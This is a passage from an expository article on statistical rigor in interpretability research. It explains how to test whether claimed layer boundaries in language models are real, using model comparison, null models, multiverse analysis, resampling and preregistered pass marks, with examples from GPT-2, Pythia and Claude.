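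$$\mathrm{AICc} = n \ln\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n} + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of layers, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and $k$ is the number of quantities the team estimated, including the noise variance. Lower scores are better.

| Curve | $k$ | Squared error, fitting half | AICc | Squared error, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 147.3 | 39.1 | 160.6 |
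| Step after layer 6 | 4 | 93.7 | 38.4 | 119.0 |
| Sigmoid | 5 | 1.7 | −3.3 | 4.6 |

A team that compared the step only with a straight line might have kept its boundary, because the step has a slightly better AICc and a clearly smaller held-out error. The sigmoid fits much better than either the step or the line. Its steepness is about 1.4, so the rise takes about three layers.

The comparison would have favored the step if accuracy had alternated between 61 and 60 up to layer 6 and between 85 and 84 from layer 7. The sigmoid could then at best have matched the step's fit, and it would have scored 6.3 points worse because of its extra parameter. Rahbar's rule is to prefer the step only if it leads by at least 4 points, and otherwise to treat the data as consistent with both.

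The held-out prompts and the AICc penalty guard against different mistakes. Held-out prompts expose a curve that has fitted the noise in one set of prompts. But if the trained model has a quirk at layer 9, it will show up on every set of prompts, and a flexible curve can fit it without losing accuracy on the held-out half. The AICc penalises that flexibility, but it assumes that errors at neighbouring layers are independent. It also counts the position of a step as one ordinary parameter, which understates the freedom gained by searching for the best position.

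Researchers should be wary of using the fitted steepness alone as evidence. Rahbar capped it at 300, and 23 per cent of his 504 fits reached the cap, many of them where he had masked so much of the input that accuracy was close to chance. Some of the steepest transitions therefore came from profiles with almost no signal. Steepness for Pythia-1.4B averaged 176 in the main results but was near zero at the end of training in a separate analysis with less data. The average over all the models in one comparison was 113, which by his formula means a rise lasting 0.04 layers, too short to resolve with one measurement per layer.

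### Repeating the search on profiles without a boundary

To account for the freedom that a search provides, researchers can run the same search on data that they know contain no boundary. A *null model* is a comparison case that lacks the claimed structure, so it shows what the method returns anyway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple way to turn the comparison into a p-value:

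$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

$T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score of the boundary in the real data, for example how much better the step fits than the smooth curve. $T_b$ is the score of the best boundary in null dataset $b$, and $B$ is the number of null datasets. The test is valid for any $B$, but $B$ limits how small the p-value can get. With 20 null datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048.

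The team has to repeat every choice that depended on the data. If they plotted five quantities and kept the one with the sharpest bend, they must do the same for each null dataset. A team that draws its boundary by eye can hide the real plot among 19 null plots and ask a colleague who hasn't seen the real one to pick the plot with the clearest boundary. A colleague who is guessing will pick the real plot 5 per cent of the time.

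Repeating the analysis on null data also shows which findings the method guarantees. Lombardo and colleagues look for one bend in each half of the network, so their rule would also find two bends in any smooth null profile, and the number of bends has a p-value of 1. The positions or sharpness of the bends could still be unlikely under the null.

For layer profiles, the most useful null datasets are usually simulations in which a smooth trend $g$ carries noise that persists from layer to layer:

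$$y_\ell = g(\ell) + w_\ell + e_\ell, \qquad w_\ell = w_{\ell-1} + \eta_\ell, \qquad e_\ell = \phi e_{\ell-1} + \nu_\ell$$

Here $\eta_\ell$ and $\nu_\ell$ are fresh random numbers at each layer. The term $w_\ell$ accumulates the $\eta_\ell$ and so drifts, while $e_\ell$ keeps only a fraction $\phi$ of its previous value and adds $\nu_\ell$. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) presents a method for finding sudden changes in data with noise of this form. Ignoring the correlation produces false boundaries, but the paper notes that correlation can make a real jump easier to detect, because neighbouring points share much of their noise and a jump between them stands out.

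In the 12-layer example, the team can guess the result without running a simulation. The best split of the noise-free fitted sigmoid comes after layer 6 and explains 93 per cent of the variance, just as in the real profile. Many simulated profiles would therefore score as well as the real one.

Testing for a boundary by shuffling the order of the layers would be misleading. Only one in 462 orderings of the twelve accuracies has a split that explains at least 93 per cent of the variance, because the six lowest values must all fall on the same side. The p-value would therefore be about 0.002. But a straight 12-layer ramp would get the same p-value, although it has no boundary. Shuffling removes the smoothness that makes a false boundary look convincing, so the test shows only that neighbouring layers have similar accuracies.

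### What each null model rules out

A null model should keep the uninteresting explanation and remove the structure that the researchers claim. The main options keep different things:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and input | The boundary appears without any training | Training produced a smooth change |
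| Random weights in a few layers | The rest of the trained network | The boundary doesn't depend on what those layers learned | Later layers changed only because their input became unfamiliar |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Distances and angles between activations | Any representation with the same geometry would give the result | Any explanation based on geometry alone |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture and part of the training | The boundary was there before the ability it is meant to explain | A smooth change developed along with the ability |
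| Simulated smooth profile | The trend and the correlation between layers | A smooth change with drifting noise | The measuring method created the step |

Running the J-lens on an untrained network with random weights would be a useful null test for Claude's late boundary, because it would show how much of the late transition comes from the lens itself. Outsiders can't do this with Claude, but they can with open models. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) defines a "trained" region by comparing a network's states with those in the later layers of trained and untrained networks. It finds that trained models enter this region at a median relative depth of 0.11. This shows where training makes a difference, but the difference could still develop smoothly.

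A rotation can't test the blocks in a CKA grid, because rotations don't change CKA. Rotation is a more informative test when a result depends on particular directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeated its search for relaying attention heads with a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. The heads it found for the real vectors scored clearly higher.

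Early checkpoints can reveal that a measure is unreliable. In Pythia-1.4B, Rahbar found some of the steepest transitions within the first 1,000 training steps, and attributes them to fitting noisy curves. He also trained probes on shuffled labels, which reduced the average steepness from 113 to 12. That control shows the probes were detecting real linguistic information, but they could pass it even if that information built up gradually.

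Sometimes a control has a sharper transition than the real data. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports a transition width of 0.55 in a model and 0.20 in a version trained for reasoning. In a scrambled control, the widths were 0.24 and 0.12, narrower in both models. According to the same paper, when the lenses are unevenly spaced, the changing distance between the layers they connect can look like a change with depth. Simulated profiles should therefore use the same spacing as the real measurements.

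Researchers can also use a null model to set a threshold. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, replaced a fixed cut-off with the value that only 5 per cent of shuffled groups of the same size would pass. Cut-offs such as the 0.94 similarity that Shao and colleagues used for idle layers could be replaced in the same way, provided the null profiles are as smooth as the real ones.

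### Dead salmon in a language model

The random network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* was a version of BERT, an early language model. Besides the chance correlations with sentiment, the paper reports that a probe trained on the network's activations could predict whether film reviews were positive with better than trivial accuracy. Random layers still pass on information about which words a text contains that a probe can use.

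The researchers then compared the trained BERT with 100 randomised versions, one layer at a time. For sentiment, every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

The edges of a "grammar band" made up of those middle layers would depend on where the p-value crossed 0.05, so testing more sentences could widen the band without any change in the network. A team that wants to claim a boundary has to compare layers with each other to test whether the advantage over the random networks changes abruptly.

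The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. All of them apply to boundaries:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings. A different set of prompts might move the boundary from layer 12 to layer 9.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly, as a step does when the profile is a ramp.
- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well. Splits after layer 9 and layer 12 might explain the same share of the variance.
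- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim: a team shows that sentiment becomes decodable at layer 13 and reports that layer 13 computes it.

According to the authors, standard statistics deals with estimation error and null models deal with much of the mismatch, but non-identifiability is the deeper problem. In their example, a network copies its input to two places, A and B, and gives a positive output if either copy is positive. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Only an experiment that sets A and B separately shows that both are active.

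The authors exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. For claims that go further, they argue that the computation required is a weak excuse, since rotating activations or randomising a few layers requires no retraining.

### Clusters of neurons and shuffled weights

Researchers have also tested boundaries between groups of neurons against a null model. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, asked whether image classifiers divide into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. They measured this with the normalised cut:

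$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections leaving group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strengths of all the connections of each neuron in the group. A low value means the groups are well separated. The clustering algorithm returns twelve groups for any network, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, ran the clustering again, and compared the results. They did this 50 times for most networks and 100 times for the largest.

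Shuffling the weights is a much better null than shuffling layers, because it keeps the weights' values and destroys only their arrangement, which is what the claim is about. A network with a few large weights and many tiny ones may be easy to divide wherever the large weights are, and this null accounts for that possibility.

The results were mixed. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffles. Medium-sized networks trained on a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, usually did not stand out from their shuffles unless the researchers used particular training methods. In an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), five of ten simple networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffles. That version describes the trained networks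 as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", so a network can be clearly more clusterable than its shuffles without having well-separated parts.

The later study also reports a post-hoc choice. Some networks had an n-cut near zero because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected, and the researchers retrained these networks until the value was clearly above zero. They explain that the low values did not reflect the bulk of the network, but the null comparison covers only the networks they kept.

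More recent studies use interventions in language models. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) compares training selected communities with training random sets of the same size. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They used ten million prompts to find the groups and another ten million to test them. After "an", one group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel. Removing these neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing six random neurons usually changed them little. The predictions also stayed largely the same when the only MLP neurons kept in the same layers were these six and four others that are active on many kinds of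 prompt.

This is stronger evidence for a component than a low n-cut, because it shows what the neurons do. On 10.3 per cent of the held-out prompts, at least one group explained the contribution of at least one layer. A success could come from any of thousands of groups, on any of several subsets of layers, so the matching null would repeat the whole search with random groups. The strict thresholds probably keep chance successes rare, but the six-neuron comparison doesn't measure how rare they are.

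### An interval for the position

If a step fits the data better than smooth alternatives, the team still has to report how precisely it knows the step's position. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for multiple change points based on moving sum procedures* (2021) notes that even a longer series doesn't reduce the error in a change-point's location to zero. A trained model has a fixed number of layers, though more prompts can reduce the noise at each one. *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (2020) constructs an interval that covers almost the whole series if the test finds no change. If the test finds one, the interval's width is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the jump relative to the noise, so halving the jump makes the interval four times as wide.

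A team can resample its prompts with replacement, recompute the profile, repeat the search, and record the boundary. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the recorded positions gives an approximate interval. Each resampled prompt should contribute its values at every layer, so that the new profiles keep the correlation between layers. *Bootstrapping confidence intervals for the change-point of time series* (2007) evaluates such intervals by whether they contain the true position at least as often as intended, and by how short they are. Intervals can miss the true position too often if their assumptions about the noise are wrong. In simulations for *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026), the proposed intervals contained the true position less often than intended when the variability of the noise changed abruptly.

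Resampling can also give a precise position for a boundary that doesn't exist. In the 12-layer example, the best split would move to the next layer only if accuracy at layer 7 fell by about four points, but the two halves of the data never differ by more than one point. Almost every new sample would therefore put the boundary after layer 6, and the interval would contain only that position. The team should compare the step with a smooth curve before reporting an interval for the boundary.

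Because the sigmoid was the better model, the team should report the range over which accuracy rises. Sentiment becomes much easier to decode between about layers 5 and 8. The team can call layers 1 to 6 "early" for convenience, but it has no evidence of a discontinuity after layer 6. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) similarly describes its early, intermediate and late stages as an interpretive summary, not as identified layer boundaries.

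At Claude's late boundary, the two sampled layers after L92 are too few for a comparison between a step and a steep smooth rise.

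## Redrawing the boundary in every defensible way

A step that fits better than any smooth curve has still been tested under only one set of choices. In the 12-layer example, the team used one kind of probe, one collection of prompts and one rule for placing the split. Another competent team might have measured the effects of patching, or looked for a bend, and put the boundary somewhere else. Disclosing these choices shows readers that there were alternatives, but not what results they would have given.

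In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the choices that a competent analyst could defend, run the analysis with every combination, and report how often the conclusion holds. Each complete combination is called a *specification*. The method comes from psychology. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that the same raw data can yield many datasets, and possibly different results, depending on how researchers exclude, transform and code them. In their example, on how fertility affects religious and political attitudes, relying on a single dataset was misleading.

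FORRT's glossary entry *Multiverse analysis* distinguishes a data multiverse, which varies how the data are processed, from a model multiverse, which applies several equally justifiable statistical models to the same data. Testing a layer boundary usually requires both, because researchers choose the prompts and the scaling as well as the rule that places the boundary. Short and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, that researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

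### Flip rate and modal share

Suppose a team claims that a 30-layer model processes sentiment in two separate stages. The team runs 12 specifications, one for each combination of three measurements, two rules for placing the boundary and two sets of prompts. This invented table shows which third of the network each specification puts the boundary in.

| Measurement | Best split, news | Best split, reviews | Furthest from chord, news | Furthest from chord, reviews |
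|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Early | Early | Early | Middle |
| Effect of patching | Early | Early | Middle | Middle |
| Similarity between layers | Late | Late | Early | Late |

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, summarises such results with two numbers. The modal share $\pi^*$ is the fraction of specifications that give the most common conclusion. The flip rate $F$ is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different conclusions. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give conclusion $c$, then

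$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}, \qquad F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

In the table, "early" appears six times, and "middle" and "late" three times each. The modal share is 6/12, or 50 per cent. The flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{6\cdot 5 + 3\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 2}{12\cdot 11} = 0.68$$

so two teams that each picked a specification at random would disagree about two times in three.

The flip rate can also show which choice matters most. If everyone agreed on the measurement, only pairs within the same row would count. Of these 18 pairs, 10 disagree, so the flip rate would be 56 per cent. Agreeing on the rule instead would leave the flip rate at 63 per cent.

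Two multiverses can have the same modal share and different flip rates. In a large multiverse with a modal share of 50 per cent, the flip rate is about 50 per cent if the other specifications all reach the same conclusion, and about 75 per cent if they all reach different ones. Neither the modal share nor the flip rate can establish that the most common conclusion is true. For example, if every measurement were a straight ramp, the best splits would all agree and the flip rate would be zero, even though a straight ramp has no natural boundary.

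### 15,840 specifications on GPT-2 small

Mahale asked whether circuits are reliable enough for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For this purpose, two analysts who study the same system with the same software should file compatible descriptions. Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using a task called indirect object identification. The model should continue a sentence like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna".

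The circuits in this study are sets of edges. An edge connects the output of one part of the model, such as an attention head or an MLP block, to an input of a later part. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score the edges, what to substitute for an ablated activation, how to measure a circuit's success, and how strictly to select edges. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run.

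The full grid had 18,480 specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, the threshold rule found no circuit, so 7,561 produced a result. Nearly all the specifications that measured the damage caused by removing a circuit produced a result, compared with only 22 per cent of those that measured how well the circuit works alone.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate it and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it includes. The numbers of specifications behind each statement were:

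| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 477 | 36 | 3,107 | 3,620 |
| Middle | 269 | 283 | 90 | 642 |
| Late | 2,153 | 657 | 489 | 3,299 |

The most common statement, found in 41.1 per cent of the results, is that many components, mainly in the early layers, are responsible for the behaviour. The next, found in 28.5 per cent, is that a few components, mainly in the late layers, are responsible. The flip rate is 73.2 per cent, compared with about 89 per cent if nine statements were equally common. It falls to 57.3 per cent if the statement mentions only the layers. Mahale tried six versions of the statement, some vaguer than others, and none held in 80 per cent of the specifications, the loosest standard in the plan.

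Agreeing on one choice would not solve the problem. The choice of how to measure a circuit's success influenced the statement most, but fixing it still leaves a flip rate of 59.4 per cent. Fixing any one of the others leaves at least 70 per cent. The success measure also had almost no effect on the size of the circuits, which depended mainly on the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts. A regulator who standardised whatever changed the circuits' size most would therefore barely reduce the disagreement about what to file.

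### Circuit size and a misleading baseline

The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and this explains much of the disagreement, including part of the conflict between the two leading conclusions. All 2,692 specifications that selected 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which must be "early, distributed" given the counts in the table. They make up 87 per cent of the specifications that reached this conclusion, the most common one. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains almost a third of the model's connections, so calling it "early" gives little information about where the behaviour happens.

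To remove this effect, Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges and considered only which layers dominated. The flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent.

That average includes the largest circuits, which always agree with one another. Leaving out the two largest sizes raises it to about 45 per cent. Most of the remaining pairs consist of two circuits with only 10 edges each, and the smallest circuits got about 51 per cent of the examples right, roughly the same as guessing between two names. An analyst could reasonably refuse to conclude anything from a circuit that can't do the task. But at every size from 20 to 2,000 edges, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs also gave different statements.

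Circuit size also distorts the comparison with chance. Mahale built 1,000 random multiverses by replacing each circuit with the same number of randomly chosen edges. When circuits of equal size were compared, the real ones had a flip rate of 27.5 per cent and the random ones 42.3 per cent. Overall, however, the real circuits had the higher rate, 73.2 per cent against 67.7 per cent, which made the discovery methods look less consistent than random selection. A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every attention head and MLP block in the model, so it always leads to the same statement, and this agreement lowers the overall flip rate of the random multiverses.

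The discovered circuits therefore contain information, but only the small ones give them an advantage over random circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits are still more consistent, for the same trivial reason.

Layer bands could produce the same illusion. If, in a 32-layer model, some specifications return bands of three layers and others return bands of 20, the wide bands will overlap with almost any other band. A random baseline should use bands of the same widths, and researchers should compare bands of similar width with each other.

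Mahale's study covers one model, one task and one software library. Larger models have more components to choose from, which could raise or lower the flip rate, and Mahale makes no claim about them. As of August 2026, a planned replication on Pythia-160m, another small model, had not been run. A program sorted the circuits by their dominant layers, so the results don't show how often layer profiles would disagree about a boundary.

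### Cutting the layers more finely

Analysts must also decide how finely to divide the network before they search it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026), a paper mostly about theories of consciousness, includes an experiment that varies this choice in three language models with between three and four billion parameters, using six prompts for each.

Khadangi made each model continue a prompt from each of its two most likely next tokens, so that the two continuations diverged. Khadangi then copied part of the model's cache, where each layer stores the information about earlier tokens that its attention heads use, from one run to the other. The goal was to find the smallest set of layers whose stored values carried over at least 80 per cent of the effect. Khadangi divided the layers into two, three, four or six groups of neighbours and copied whole groups rather than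 testing layers one by one.

| Number of groups | Smallest sufficient share of the layers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.417 |
| 6 | 0.396 |

With two groups, the smallest sufficient share of the layers can only be half or all of them. An average of 0.611 would result if half the layers were enough for 14 of the 18 prompts and the other four needed both halves. With four groups, each half is still available as a pair of quarters, and one quarter or three quarters also become possible. The smallest sufficient share can therefore only stay the same or fall. Khadangi describes the fall as expected.

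A statement such as "the effect needs 61 per cent of the layers" is therefore partly about the size of the groups, and it means little unless the author reports that size. The location of the selected layers is more stable, but it still changes with the partition. The Jaccard overlap between the sets that different partitions selected (the number of layers in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged between 0.64 and 0.71, depending on the model. Khadangi takes this as a reason not to treat one exact layer boundary as true for every architecture.

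### Different circuits, one mechanism

If different analyses of a model return different circuits, the model might still have a single mechanism that many circuits capture equally well. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence for this in five Pythia models. They used a copying task like the one that induction circuits solve, but with distracting tokens between the sequence and its repeat. They searched for circuits separately on four groups of words, from rarer to more common, and on a mixture of all four. They ran each search three times per model, which gave 75 circuits in total.

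In every model, the edges of circuits from the same group of words overlapped slightly more than those of circuits from different groups, so by this measure the circuits seemed to specialise. But in the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, even two runs on the same group overlapped by only 0.39 on average, compared with 0.37 for different groups.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started from the edges common to all five conditions and added edges found for only one group. The average gain on the other conditions was between 81 and 97 per cent of the gain on that group, which suggests that the added edges were not specialised for it. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance. In the same four models, copying activations from one group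 of words to another made the output follow the source at least 94 per cent of the time.

To check whether these tests could detect specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the two behaviours relied on different components, and the tests correctly found differences in both structure and function.

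One result fits less well. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92 per cent on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 72 per cent on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

Mahale also tested whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable and concluded that they were not. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit gets right barely helps predict which ones another will get right. This is good evidence that the circuits don't behave identically, but weaker evidence that their mechanisms differ. Two accurate circuits could share a mechanism and still make their few errors on different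 examples, and circuits that perform at chance may have no working mechanism to compare. Adding edges from one circuit to another and swapping activations, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

Even if many circuits implement the same mechanism, this helps only some claims. The claim that "the model copies by finding the earlier match" could hold across any number of different circuits, but "the early layers do it" could not if half of the equally good circuits lie mainly in the late layers. A researcher drawing a band of layers could still keep what most specifications share, the approach that worked for the edges. If nearly all specifications include layers 12 to 24 but only some include layers 9 to 11, the researcher can report layers 12 to 24 and leave 9 to 11 unassigned.

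### Several perfect answers, or one noisy estimate

More data would reduce some kinds of disagreement, but not the kind that Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. On average, each had 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started with two algorithms that compute XOR and found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network.

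This is an extreme case of non-identifiability. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on up to four tasks at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Nobody can count the circuits in a language model this way, so it is unclear how far these results apply to such models.

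Méloux and his colleagues note that several valid explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a model. But a researcher who claims that a boundary is a property of the network needs a reason to prefer it to equally good alternatives.

In a second paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample of prompts. They resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, using GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model on three tasks. The resulting circuits overlapped by an average of 0.56. One reason they differed is that an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, and with a popular fast approximation it was often larger than the mean.

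Changing the settings could alter the circuit more than changing the prompts did. In one Llama model, a circuit of 10 edges shared only three with a reference circuit of 28 edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet their error rates on the task were almost the same, at 20 and 19 per cent.

Non-identifiability would produce nearly disjoint circuits with similar errors, but the paper cautions that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because small samples and approximations may cause some of the variation. It recommends reporting how much a circuit changes under resampling, and tentatively suggests an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

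A team with an unstable layer boundary can add prompts to test whether noise is the cause. If the proposed locations converge, the instability was mostly due to noise. If layers 9 and 15 remain equally good candidates, the team needs an experiment that would give different results depending on which layer is the boundary, and it should report both layers until it has those results.

### Choosing the specifications

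Flip rates and modal shares depend on which specifications are listed, so whoever writes the list can skew them. In the invented table, the most common conclusion was "early". Suppose the team adds two more ways of measuring similarity that give the same answers as the first. Nine specifications now give "late", eight give "early" and three give "middle", so the most common conclusion has changed without any new evidence. Researchers should count closely related measurements as one, or report each family of measurements separately. Mahale avoided a similar problem in the GPT-2 grid. Two of the ablation methods never use the corrupted prompts, so combining them with all four kinds of corruption would have counted the same analysis four times.

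Leaving a choice off the list can be just as misleading, and some choices are easy to miss. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in mathematical proofs and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. They ranked each model's attention heads by the number of selected connections passing through them. The top ten heads in the two models had an average overlap of 0.67, which would suggest a shared circuit, but most of the overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had tied scores, and the software ranked tied heads in the order it listed them, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

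Other conclusions in the same study were robust. Sheng and Fu ranked three training methods by the size of the resulting circuits. For each type of circuit, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention heads.

The claim determines which specifications belong in the same multiverse, and studies that look for different changes need separate ones. A team that claims only a jump in probe accuracy should use only the first row of the invented table, where half of the pairs disagree. A team that claims the model has two separate stages needs all three rows, because real stages should show up in more than one measurement.

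Under Mahale's protocol, researchers declare the choices and options in advance, with a citation for each, and publish the rule that turns a result into a conclusion. The declaration should also include a minimum standard of quality. Without one, a critic could inflate the flip rate with analyses that nobody would trust, and a supporter could drop inconvenient analyses after seeing the results. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025), a tutorial, suggests gathering the list of specifications from other researchers instead of having the team write it, which should make the list more objective.

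Specifications that find no boundary should count as results. Counting them in the GPT-2 study would have made "no circuit" the most common outcome, at 52 per cent of the 15,840 specifications, and reduced the leading statement's share from 41 to 20 per cent. Mahale reports the discarded specifications but computes the flip rate without them. For layers, "no boundary" is one of the conclusions at issue, so leaving it out would bias the result towards finding a boundary.

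The specifications in a multiverse analysis can share a flaw even if the list is fair. An analysis of Claude's late boundary could vary the prompts, the threshold and the details of the J-lens, and most specifications would probably still show a transition near the end, because the lens guarantees one. The list should therefore include measurements that don't use the lens.

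## Testing the boundary on evidence that did not draw it

If most defensible analyses put a boundary in the same place, it doesn't depend on one team's choices, but it may still depend on the prompts those analyses share or on a flaw in the instrument they all use. To find out, researchers have to fix the boundary and then test it on evidence that played no part in choosing it.

Fresh prompts are usually the easiest evidence of this kind to get. Suppose probe accuracy in a 32-layer model jumps after layer 12. If a second set of prompts gives a jump of the same size in the same place, the jump wasn't a fluke of the first set. However, new prompts would also reproduce a smooth rise or an artefact of the probe.

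If the effect of patching also changes abruptly after layer 12, the discontinuity probably isn't an artefact of the probes. This still doesn't show that the layers on each side do different jobs, because two quantities can change at the same depth for unrelated reasons. To support that claim, researchers need an intervention that has a different effect on each side of the boundary.

### Freezing the boundary and the pass mark

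Before looking at the new evidence, the team should write down the boundary, the measurement and the result needed to pass. If accuracy was about 60 per cent up to layer 12 and 85 per cent afterwards, the team might reasonably require a rise of at least 10 points between layers 12 and 13, and of no more than 3 points between any other neighbouring layers. A straight ramp from 60 to 85 per cent would fail because it rises by 0.8 points per layer. Fixing the boundary in advance also makes the test more sensitive, because the critical value is lower for testing one position than for searching over several.

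If the new evidence comes from splitting one dataset, the two parts should differ in everything that might have produced the boundary by chance. Suppose a team fills each of 40 sentence templates with each of 16 word pairs, giving 640 items. After a random split, nearly every template and pair will appear in both halves, so a quirk of one template can affect both. The team could instead choose the boundary using 20 templates and 8 pairs, then test it on the remaining 20 templates and 8 pairs. Each step then uses only 160 items, but new prompts are easy to write.

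A pass mark is informative only if the claim can fail it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four pass marks before analysing a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets. One required the model's outputs to match those of an exact algorithm almost perfectly. The difference was 1.74 times the limit, and McCann reported a near miss without changing the limit. Another pass mark compared the model's weights with a description that McCann had built from those same weights, so the model passed automatically.

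The other two pass marks required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of patching or ablating each component. For patching, the planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs. McCann replaced it with a method that is mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measured effects, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. The thresholds hadn't changed, but the new method was guaranteed to meet them, and McCann treats these passes as sanity checks. The tests became informative when McCann used one training run to predict effects in the others. Those correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the pass mark. That failure led to the paper's main finding, that separately trained copies hold similar information in rotated coordinates.

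Researchers need to fix both the measurement and the threshold before looking at the new data, and use a null model to check that the test can fail. For example, the prediction that the J-lens will read out Claude's next token in the last few layers would pass on any fresh prompts, because the lens guarantees that result. Predictions often fail when the test makes failure possible, as *Before the Choice* and Mahale's study of GPT-2 circuits both found.

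### Blending two countries

The best independent evidence for a boundary in Claude comes from an experiment on ambiguous inputs in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to one version of global workspace theory, content enters the brain's workspace by "ignition", in which one interpretation of the input suddenly becomes dominant. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the brain should therefore settle on one interpretation rather than a mixture of both. If Claude's workspace starts at about L38, Claude might also settle on one interpretation there.

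The authors took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. Every token enters the model as a list of numbers called its embedding, and the blend was a weighted average of two embeddings:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. For each combination they moved $\alpha$ from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A) and recorded the residual stream at the blended token. They then measured how far each activation had moved along the straight line from the pure-B activation to the pure-A activation at the same layer:

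$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\langle h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0),\; h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rangle}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}$$

This share is 0 at one end and 1 at the other by definition, so only the values in between are informative. In the early layers, the share roughly followed the input, so a blend with 30 per cent of country A gave a share near 0.3. From about layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold value of $\alpha$.

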